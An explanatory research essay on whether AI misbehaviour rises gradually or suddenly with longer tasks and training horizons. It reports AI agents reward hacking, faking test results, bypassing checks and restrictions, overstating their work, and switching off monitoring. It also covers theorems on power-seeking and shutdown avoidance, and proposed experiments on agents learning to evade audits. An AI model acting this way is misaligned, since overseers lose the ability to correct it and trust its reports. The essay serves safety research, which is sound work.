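At least on SWE-bench, the main finding doesn't follow automatically from models making more mistakes on harder tasks. If harder tasks simply lowered every test's pass rate equally, error-incoherence would fall, because for a single test it equals the pass rate. Another commenter had thought the finding was trivial, reasoning that mistakes are random and harder tasks produce more of them.

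### Repeated failures on METR's tasks

METR's data suggest that failures on some tasks become less random as the tasks get longer. Most repeated attempts at a METR task end the same way, and Zhao used pairs of attempts to estimate how this varies with task length. In his model, two attempts at a task are as likely to both succeed as a single attempt at a task that is longer by some fixed factor. This factor was about 1.6 for the median AI on the January suite.

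One can calculate error-incoherence from these two chances. On tasks at the 50% time horizon, a single attempt succeeds half the time and, with a factor of 1.6, two attempts both succeed 39% of the time. The difference, 0.11, is the variance. Dividing it by the total error of 0.5 gives an error-incoherence of 22%. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks, assuming a slope of 1 in METR's curve.

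| Task length | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time horizon | 80% | 72% | 42% |
| The time horizon | 50% | 39% | 22% |
| Four times the time horizon | 20% | 14% | 8% |

These figures come from a fitted curve and depend on its assumptions. The fall happens because more of the longer tasks are beyond the AI's ability, and it fails those every time. Such failures count as bias even though they don't involve a wrong goal.

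Differences in scoring probably explain much of the contrast with SWE-bench. METR records only whether an attempt passed, so an agent that deletes the data and one that runs out of time get the same score. On SWE-bench, the researchers scored every unit test separately, including tests that check whether older features still work, so an agent can fail different tests each time by breaking different features. Failures can therefore look random or consistent depending on how much detail researchers record.

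### What the result means for the two views

Hägele and colleagues found that the same bad outcome recurred less often as the work got longer. If long tasks led models to pursue wrong goals coherently, one would expect it to recur more often. The result is therefore evidence against that form of the discontinuity view in the settings they tested.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so the result is of little use for predicting how much harm to expect. Suppose a model's error is 10% on short tasks, half of it bias, and 40% on long tasks, a quarter of it bias. The bias has doubled from 5 to 10 percentage points, even though it makes up a smaller share of the error. Something similar happened on GPQA, where both bias and variance were higher on questions that took longer, and variance rose faster.

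Random failures may also increase suddenly. An agent could start making scattered mistakes as soon as it loses a safety rule when software summarises its context, while purposeful misconduct could become more common gradually. Researchers still need to test for a breakpoint to learn whether failures increase suddenly or gradually. Hägele and colleagues did not run such a test.

Whether failures are random or purposeful matters for choosing a remedy. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Developers could therefore reduce random errors by running a model several times, but this would not correct a wrong goal. Repeated runs also help little once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

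Hägele and colleagues add a caveat about badly specified goals. They divide bias into how far the model departs from the goal it was trained on and how far that goal departs from what its developers wanted. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink, but the second would remain and could come to dominate. For example, a model trained to make tests pass might become extremely reliable at faking the results. The tasks in the study had clear correct answers, so this second kind of bias had little chance to appear. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

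The models date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and at least one 2026 model has since misbehaved in ways that looked purposeful. The tasks were also short by current standards. A SWE-bench run ended after 250 messages or one hour, and most of the other tests asked for a single answer.

### Newer studies of longer tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on day-long agent tasks. The nearest study, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. For the strongest models, the variance in success rates between tasks was at least 2.37 times as high for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as for the shortest ones. This does not measure variation between attempts at the same task, so a model that passes nearly all the short tasks and half the long ones will have a high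 ratio even if it does exactly the same thing every time.

Khanal and colleagues also detected "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps. It could wrongly flag a sensible change of plan, and it would miss an agent that repeats one command forever.

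*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports, based on more than 3,100 agent runs, that planning errors and forgetting became the main obstacles as tasks got longer. Both are failures of ability that can occur randomly or in the same way every time, so the study does not settle whether failures become more purposeful.

### A repeat on day-long tasks

A better test would use current models and have researchers set the length of the work. They could ask an agent to move a company's customer accounts to a new system, with enough accounts for about one, five or 24 hours of work. The longer versions should begin with the same accounts as the shorter ones, and later work should depend on some earlier decisions, as in the depot experiment.

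With 20 such jobs, three lengths and 30 runs of each, the experiment would need 1,800 runs and about 18,000 hours of agent time. That is 750 days for one agent, but a large developer could run them in parallel. The researchers should spread the runs of each job over several days. Zhao warns that runs launched together may fail together from a shared technical fault, which would look like bias.

The researchers would replace a single pass or fail with a fixed list of outcomes for each run: which balances are wrong, which logs are missing, which permissions the agent still holds, and whether its final report is true. They could then calculate bias and variance for each outcome, and should publish the amounts of both as well as their shares of the total error.

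Experiments should also compare how agents reach their results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for whether repeated runs reach the same result and whether they involve similar actions in a similar order. If an agent repeatedly obtained a permission the job did not require, but in a different way each time, that would suggest a purpose more strongly than a single repeated mistake would.

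Error-incoherence is high for any rare event, so rare misconduct needs a further test. If an agent switches off its monitoring in one run out of a hundred, researchers could restore that run to its state an hour before the act and continue it 30 times. If the agent switched off the monitoring in only one or two continuations, the original act was probably an accident. If it did so in 27, something in the agent's record, such as a plan or a misunderstanding, had already made the act likely.

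The researchers could test whether the agent had a plan or had misunderstood its task by blocking the command it had used. An agent that had misunderstood might report the error or carry on with the accounts, while one that wanted to avoid monitoring would look for another way to do so. The monitoring must not interfere with the job, or an agent might switch it off just to finish the work.

Scattered errors that increased steadily from one hour to 24 would favour the smooth view. The strongest evidence for the discontinuity view would be a harmful outcome that was almost absent at one and five hours but common at 24, and that agents kept finding new ways to reach when researchers blocked the old ones.

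## Lengthening the horizon over which a model is trained

Giving a finished model longer tasks changes the situations it faces, but not what its training rewarded. Lengthening the training horizon, so that actions also get credit for later rewards, can teach a model to give up immediate reward for larger rewards further in the future, including by taking harmful actions.

### An incentive that flips at 20 steps

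Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step by working, or spend 10 steps acquiring a resource and then earn 2 points per step. Over H steps, working from the start earns H points, while acquiring the resource first earns 2(H − 10), which is more only if H is greater than 20. The best policy therefore changes from never acquiring the resource at a horizon of 19 steps to always acquiring it at 21.

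The horizon at which the flip occurs depends on the resource. If acquiring the resource takes c steps and multiplies earnings by m, doing so increases total earnings when the horizon H exceeds mc/(m − 1). For example, a resource that takes 10 steps to acquire and raises earnings by a tenth is worth acquiring only if the horizon is longer than 110 steps.

The flip also depends on how the developer limits the horizon. Many training methods use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a cut-off, so a point t steps ahead counts as γ^t points now. Acquiring the resource is then worthwhile when 2γ^10 > 1, or γ > 0.933. At that threshold, the effective horizon, which researchers often calculate as 1/(1 − γ), is about 15 steps rather than 20.

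A trained model will not choose the better option every time. A logistic curve is a common way to describe imperfect choice:

chance of acquiring = 1 / (1 + e^(−(H − 20)/5))

Here H − 20 is the number of points gained by acquiring the resource, and the 5 sets how noisy the choice is.

| Training horizon | Points from working | Points from acquiring first | Perfect agent acquires | Imperfect agent acquires |
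|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0 | never | 12% |
| 15 steps | 15 | 10 | never | 27% |
| 20 steps | 20 | 20 | either | 50% |
| 25 steps | 25 | 30 | always | 73% |
| 30 steps | 30 | 40 | always | 88% |
| 40 steps | 40 | 60 | always | 98% |

As the horizon lengthens, the imperfect agent shifts gradually towards acquiring resources. Even a perfect agent shifts gradually when its behavior is averaged over a variety of jobs. If the resources in different jobs all double earnings but take anywhere from 1 to 100 steps to acquire, the perfect agent starts acquiring them at horizons ranging from 2 to 200 steps, depending on the job.

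A gradual rise in resource gathering can therefore be made up of many sharp flips. A sharp rise is not enough to establish the discontinuity view either, because anyone who knew the payoffs could have calculated the 20 steps in advance. But on real projects nobody knows the payoffs of things like extra server access, so developers might not predict the flip.

### Which goals make power worth having

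The example has only one resource and one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, most goals favour keeping options open.

Their theorems concern finite Markov decision processes. In these, the agent always knows which of a fixed list of states it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. They define the power of a state as the reward a perfect agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

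POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the maximum total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction converts the total to a per-step scale.

The main condition is a symmetry in which the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures open after another. Turner and colleagues then take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other, and this is what they mean by "most" reward functions. An agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so one that maximises its long-run average reward will usually do better by avoiding it.

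The discount factor determines how strict the symmetry has to be. Some of the theorems hold for every γ, but they require entire futures to match, which happens in few environments. When γ is 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so only the places where the agent can end up have to match. When γ is 0, the agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward, so if rewards are independent across states, it has no reason to prefer the action that leaves more options for later.

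A small invented case shows what can happen in between. An agent can go left into room A and stay there, or go right through a corridor B and then stay in the better of rooms C and D. Each place pays a random amount between 0 and 1 per step. On a per-step scale, going left is worth A, and going right is worth (1 − γ)B plus γ times the larger of C and D. Going right is best for a share of reward functions equal to

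1/2 + γ/6

That share is 50% when γ is 0, 65% when γ is 0.9, and almost 67% when γ is close to 1. For any one reward function, the best choice switches at most once as γ rises, but the share across all reward functions rises linearly with γ.

Turner and colleagues did not prove that lengthening the horizon always has such a smooth effect, but they did prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

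Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks are not optimal policies. A network may not even have learned to aim at the reward used in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing an agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. It shows that this condition is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of decision procedures, including some that learn.

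*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that training gives an agent a random goal from all those consistent with the training rewards, and argues that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The assumption of randomness is the weak point, because if training tends to produce short-range goals, the agent is much less likely to have a goal that makes avoiding shutdown worthwhile.

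Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a later step in the argument. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise find power useful and still refuse to do what is needed to get it.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3 on 76 tasks, looking for behaviour that would serve many different goals. Compared with the version trained only on example answers, a net ten tasks shifted towards such behaviour after preference training, and a net ten shifted away from it by the end of reinforcement learning. In this model, at least, more reinforcement learning therefore does not steadily increase power-seeking. The study compared stages of training and did not vary the training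 horizon.

### Credit for one step or for the whole episode

The closest experiment to a test of the training horizon is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that gives each action credit only for the reward at its own step. That reward can include an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base the score on what actually happens afterwards.

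In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but was not asked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the test-writing step credit for the success of the code, so it favoured tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, one agent trained this way, which had to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent did sort the list. Across the problems, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the agents' own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

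In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent given ordinary training exceeded that limit by making its summaries sound more positive or negative depending on nationality, which the monitor did not catch. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

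Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked why MONA would avoid trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. David Lindner, one of the researchers, answered that the rating model probably also gave higher ratings to thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's good behaviour therefore depends partly on the rating model. Both methods used the same rating model, so it does not explain the difference between them.

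Both environments had only two steps, so the researchers compared training horizons of one and two steps. The comparison shows that the horizon matters, but not whether its effect is sudden or gradual.

The researchers did vary the horizon gradually in a third environment, a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. They calculated the best policy for horizons from 1 step to the full 50.

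With accurate approval scores, the agent did the job properly at a horizon of one step, and reward hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. With noisy scores, agents with short horizons often failed at the job, longer horizons produced the intended behaviour, and still longer ones produced hacking. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. This fits the resource example, where the switch to investing comes at a longer horizon if the investment takes more resources. It also suggests why the overall hacking rate can rise gradually. The calculated policy either hacks or does not from a given starting position, but some positions are closer to a successful hack than others and so would switch to hacking at shorter horizons.

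The agent in these runs followed a table of calculated moves, so imperfect learning could not have affected the result. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network on the same grid, they again compared only two settings.

They also warn against assuming that behaviour changes steadily with the horizon. In a three-step example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, and one that looks ahead to the end earns 91 again. Testing only the shortest and longest horizons would miss the failure at two steps.

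### How long the training horizon will get

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, worked on MONA and the power-seeking theorems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he accepted that developers might accidentally train models to deceive. But he did not expect them to use reinforcement learning over year-long runs, and guessed the runs would last "a week or a month at most". He predicted that, by default, a model would learn to take opportunities to cheat for a high score at the end of that period. In his view, taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-range goals.

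Shah was guessing what developers will do, not reporting what they do now. He also acknowledged that deception learned on shorter tasks might generalise to longer ones. He knew of no argument that ruled this out, but did not consider it the most likely outcome.

Paul Christiano has argued that developers will have a reason to keep lengthening the horizon, even if they only want help with short tasks. Suppose an AI writes software for a business. The developer could judge the code by reading it, or run it and measure what happens in the first hour. Running it is often more informative, but training on the results also rewards code that hides faults, falsifies logs or manipulates user reports during that hour.

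Weeks later the developer might discover the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back. The obvious remedy is to label those cases as misconduct and train on them. This lengthens the training horizon, because the model is now rewarded or penalized for actions based on what came to light weeks afterwards. The model may have learned not to tamper, or it may have learned only to avoid tampering that the developer would discover within those weeks. In the second case, the developer will have to lengthen the horizon again.

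Christiano adds that this could happen through selection alone. Imagine that 95% of models have short-term goals and tamper whenever it pays, while 5% have long-term goals and wait. If each round of corrections removes nine tenths of the first group and none of the second, the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two. (The removal rate is invented, and the example leaves out honest models, which would survive as well.)

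One critic replied that the tampering would hurt the business, much as a dishonest employee would, so the business would want to fix the cause. Christiano agreed that tampering would be harmful enough to notice. But he worried that a little retraining would make the visible problem go away, and that companies under competitive pressure would settle for that. His "wild" guess was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time.

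The two positions differ less than they seem to. Feedback that arrives three weeks late still falls within Shah's one-month horizon, and if nearly all tampering is discovered by then, developers have little reason to train over longer horizons. Christiano's argument undermines Shah's conclusion only if some tampering stays hidden for much longer, or if models that learn to care about next month also start to care about next year. An experiment could test the second possibility.

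### A sweep from 1 to 1,000 steps

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on models that behave well in training to gain power later, calls for experiments on goals that extend beyond the training episode. Nobody seems to have varied the training horizon of a language model over a wide range and looked for such goals.

The supply depot from the earlier experiments would be a suitable setting. Researchers would train four versions of one base model, crediting each action with the rewards over the next 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the version. All four would do the same jobs in episodes of 2,000 steps and use the same amount of computation, because only the calculation of credit would differ. A cut-off is better than a discount factor here because it prevents rewards beyond the limit from directly influencing an action.

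The training jobs should include investments that break even after about 5, 50 and 500 steps. The 100-step version should learn to make the first two but not the third. If it makes all three, its real training horizon is longer than the researchers intended.

After training, each version gets an offer it has never seen before. It can put ten steps of work into supplies that become available only after the episode ends, when the same agent begins its next one. Its instructions are to produce as much as possible in this episode and leave no stock behind. Accepting the offer loses the agent points and breaks an instruction, and training never gave any version credit for anything so late.

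A version that had learned to invest might stock up out of habit. As a control, the researchers should offer otherwise identical supplies that expire before anyone can use them. They should judge each version by how much more often it accepts the useful supplies than the useless ones.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a much simpler test of this kind. An agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. Training counted only the current round's reward, and simple learning algorithms learned to defect. But agents sometimes learned to cooperate under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth. The copying favoured agents that did well over many rounds, so it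 lengthened the horizon even though the discount factor stayed the same. One common algorithm, Q-learning, also sometimes learned to cooperate without any copying.

A developer who trains several versions and keeps whichever performs best over a month could have the same effect, so researchers should decide before the sweep which versions to keep. Approval scores can also accidentally depend on later outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the score for a loan summary on the decision that a fixed model then made from it, the agent resumed encoding nationality, although its nominal horizon was still one step.

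Even with equal computation, the versions may learn different amounts. If each step's reward varies randomly by about 1 point, independently of the others, the total over 1,000 steps varies by about 32, which makes it harder to tell which action helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) likewise found that larger discount factors made learning less stable. The 1,000-step version might therefore decline the offer only because it had learned very little. To check for this, researchers should also compare the versions at points in training where they do equally well on ordinary jobs. They should use several such points, because the trend in OLMo-3 reversed partway through training.

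If the results at 100 and 1,000 steps differed greatly, versions in between would be needed, as in the splicing experiment. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten discount factors in a simple foraging game, most of them with about twice the effective horizon of the one before. As the rewards became more spread out, the best effective horizon stayed at about 16 steps and then rose to about 32. This change may look abrupt only because there was no setting between the two.

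Researchers would also need to repeat the training from different random starts. Testing one version on 500 offers gives a precise rate for that version, but the rate could still be a fluke of training. With three training runs at each of two horizons, the three highest rates would all fall at the longer horizon 1 time in 20 even if the horizon made no difference. With five runs at each horizon, the five highest would all fall there 1 time in 252.

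### What each view predicts about the sweep

The table gives invented results, showing how much more often each version accepts the useful supplies than the useless ones.

| Training horizon | No carry-over | Gradual carry-over | Sudden carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 steps | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 steps | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Shah's default prediction is the first column, where models learn to pursue reward only within the training horizon. The first two columns are both compatible with the smooth view, because in each the result at the longest horizon can be correctly predicted from the results at the three shorter ones. The last column would favour the discontinuity view, provided the rise appeared in most training runs and stayed steep when researchers added intermediate horizons.

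A sudden rise in investments that pay off within the training horizon would not count, because all the versions should make such investments once they become profitable, as in the 20-step example.

Even the longest horizon in the sweep is short compared with those that Shah and Christiano have in mind. An agent that takes two hundred steps in ten minutes gets through 1,000 in less than an hour and about 200,000 in a week. If no version accepted the offer, Shah's prediction would have passed a test at a horizon 200 times shorter than his week. If many did, Thorstad's objection would still apply, because a model that breaks a rule about leftover stock may be unwilling to do anything worse. (A model that recognised the offer as a test might also turn it down for that reason.)

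Testing Christiano's argument requires a further experiment, in which researchers lengthen the horizon in response to the model's cheating. They could start with the 10-step version and let it falsify stock counts in ways that a check at step 10 would miss. An audit at step 100 would catch some of the false counts. The researchers would penalise those and extend the credit to 100 steps, then do the same with an audit at step 1,000.

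Finally, they would check the records at step 1,500, later than any audit used in training. If the model learned not to falsify counts, the false counts that only this check could catch should have become rarer along with the rest. If they stayed as common or increased while the others disappeared, the model would have learned to get past the audits, as Christiano fears.

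## Comparing tests before release with behaviour in real use

A developer has usually run thousands of short tests on an agent before releasing it. Once people give the agent longer jobs, the developer can check whether those tests predicted its behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI described a case where the tests had failed to do so.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff, and during that use the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction.

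OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just single actions, and can pause the run. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

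OpenAI's experience looks much like what the discontinuity view predicts. The company tested a model, then gave it longer work and saw failures that it calls novel. It also found that each step in a run could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

On the smooth view, the incidents had two causes, persistence and forgetting. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts gets past in 3% of cases, and a model that makes 100 attempts gets past in 63%. The persistent model does not change during the run. In a short test that allowed only ten attempts, it would get past about 10% of the time and would still be trying at the end in the other 90%. A developer who recorded those continued attempts could have anticipated the problem.

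In one incident the model took about an hour to get past a restriction. Many existing tests last longer than that, so a test with a similar restriction might have exposed the behaviour without running for several days. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting cannot explain every incident, because in another one the model openly told the user that it was working around a check, which shows it knew the check was there.

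The remedies' success gives some support to the smooth view. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on the tests built from incidents, it also behaved more safely in real use, so tests can predict long-run behaviour once their designers know what to look for. OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the user controls together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters because a monitor can stop misconduct without making the model less inclined to it.

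### The same model on short tasks

The most important missing evidence is how the same model behaves on matched short tasks. OpenAI's existing tests may have differed from the real jobs in content as well as length, and a test can reveal persistence only if it includes a restriction the model has a reason to get past. A matched short task would present the same restriction as the real job, with the same reason to get past it, soon after the run starts. It would also give the model just as long to keep trying.

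The table gives invented rates at which the model gets past a restriction, depending on what causes the misconduct.

| When the model meets the restriction | Persistence | Forgetting | Another effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| After 1,000 steps | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After 1,000 steps, with the instructions repeated | 20% | 1% | 20% |

If persistence were the cause, the model would misbehave as often on the matched short tasks. If forgetting were the cause, repeating the instructions would remove the problem. A high rate of misbehaviour that appeared only after 1,000 steps and continued despite the reminder would be the best evidence for the discontinuity view, though researchers would need to test lengths in between to see whether it had appeared suddenly.

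OpenAI should also test earlier models on the long tasks. Its account compares an older generation of models with a new one that was trained differently and used for longer work. If the earlier models also misbehaved after 1,000 steps, task length would matter even without the new training.

OpenAI published no rates either. If the misconduct occurred in one run in a thousand, 300 tests would miss it 74% of the time, even if they were as long and realistic as the real jobs. If it occurred in one run in ten, 300 tests like that would almost certainly have caught it, so the existing tests would have missed it for some other reason.

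Tests before release sometimes give the right warning. OpenAI reported in its system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tests more readily than GPT-5.5 did. METR also found a great deal of misconduct when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version.

### Rates in real coding sessions

Records of ordinary use can supply some of the missing rates. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents and agreed to publish the logs. The research group Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from this collection and its own work for two kinds of misconduct. It found a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its work without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and a severe case of an agent overstating what it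 had achieved in 1.8%. Transluce counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

Transluce compared the rates for different models but did not break them down by session length. If the hazard were constant, a rate of 1.9% per session would rise to about 17% in sessions ten times as long. That forecast is hard to test on this collection, which contains almost no long unattended runs. Baumann and colleagues found that the median turn by Anthropic's Claude Code (its work between one user message and the next) took about 20 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all prompts, so even a session of several hours may be a series of short, supervised runs.

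Sorting the sessions by length would not solve the problem, because users chose how long their sessions lasted instead of being assigned a length. When an agent misbehaves, the user's objection lengthens the session by a turn. But a user who discovers something serious may end the session early. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the bias could go either way.

Many sessions also contain no review that an agent could bypass, and longer sessions are more likely to reach one. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of bypassing a check, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review.

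A larger study illustrates how comparing sessions by length can be misleading when users choose the length. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat. Sessions with command-line agents were longer than those with agents built into a code editor, with a median of five user messages compared with three, but had fewer problems per turn (0.051 compared with 0.132). These figures could be misread as showing that agents behave better in longer sessions.

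The two groups, however, used different agents for different work. Tang and colleagues also counted a problem only if the developer complained about it, and developers who delegate larger jobs may notice fewer problems. The command-line group's problems were not always milder. When an agent damaged something, the damage affected systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases in that group, compared with 1.6% in the editor group. Tang and colleagues have published data on every session, so other researchers could compare longer and shorter sessions with the same tool. That would remove the error caused by comparing different tools, but developers would still have chosen the session lengths themselves.

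### A time horizon that depends on cheating

Misconduct can also distort measurements of how long a task a model can complete. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating (its word for reward hacking) than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

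| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 131 days, as they did on METR's January suite, an increase of that size would take about 20 months.

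The estimate is even less reliable because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. As in Thaman's tests, either the length or the difficulty of the tasks could have caused this.

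Plots of misconduct against time horizon are therefore hard to interpret, because the time horizon depends on how researchers score cheating. If they count it as success, the models that cheat most get the longest time horizons, and misconduct appears to rise with ability. If they count it as failure, the same models get shorter time horizons, which could hide a real rise. It is safer to plot misconduct against something the agent's conduct cannot change, such as an assigned number of steps or the time a person needs for each task.

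### Forecasting misconduct before release

OpenAI has tested whether it can predict rates of misconduct before release, although not for longer runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. The share of replacements with a given kind of misconduct was their forecast of its rate after release. For GPT-5.4 they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before they looked at the real figures. (They had updated the method after the model's release.)

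The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly good. Across several models, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where it changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Where they could compare their method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked misconduct before, their method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

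The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real software. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

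A high correlation can be easy to achieve if some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model. On their main score, the simulation was no better overall than this forecast. But it beat the forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the kinds a developer most needs to predict.

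The method can show how a model responds after a long conversation, but not how it would behave over the next thousand steps, because the model writes only one reply. Williams and colleagues also applied it to about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff, using another model to simulate the tools. A single turn in these runs can include many actions, but the team regenerated only the last turn, so mistakes could not accumulate across turns.

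Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test at all. A prompt that gets a safe answer may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimated p for every prompt in a test and converted it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They found that the highest score in a set of prompts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to larger sets of prompts.

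Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. A straight line means −ln p falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, when no prompt in the small test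 had made the harmful choice the more likely one.

Using a hundred times more prompts differs from making a run a hundred times longer, because each prompt is drawn independently from the same source, while step 5,000 of a run depends on the 4,999 steps before it. But researchers could adapt the method by collecting the moments in short runs when an agent has a chance to misbehave, regenerating its next action many times at each one to estimate p, and extending the line to the number of such moments in a long run. The forecast would assume that long runs contain more of the same situations, not new and riskier ones. This assumption is close to the smooth view, so a badly wrong forecast would count against that view.

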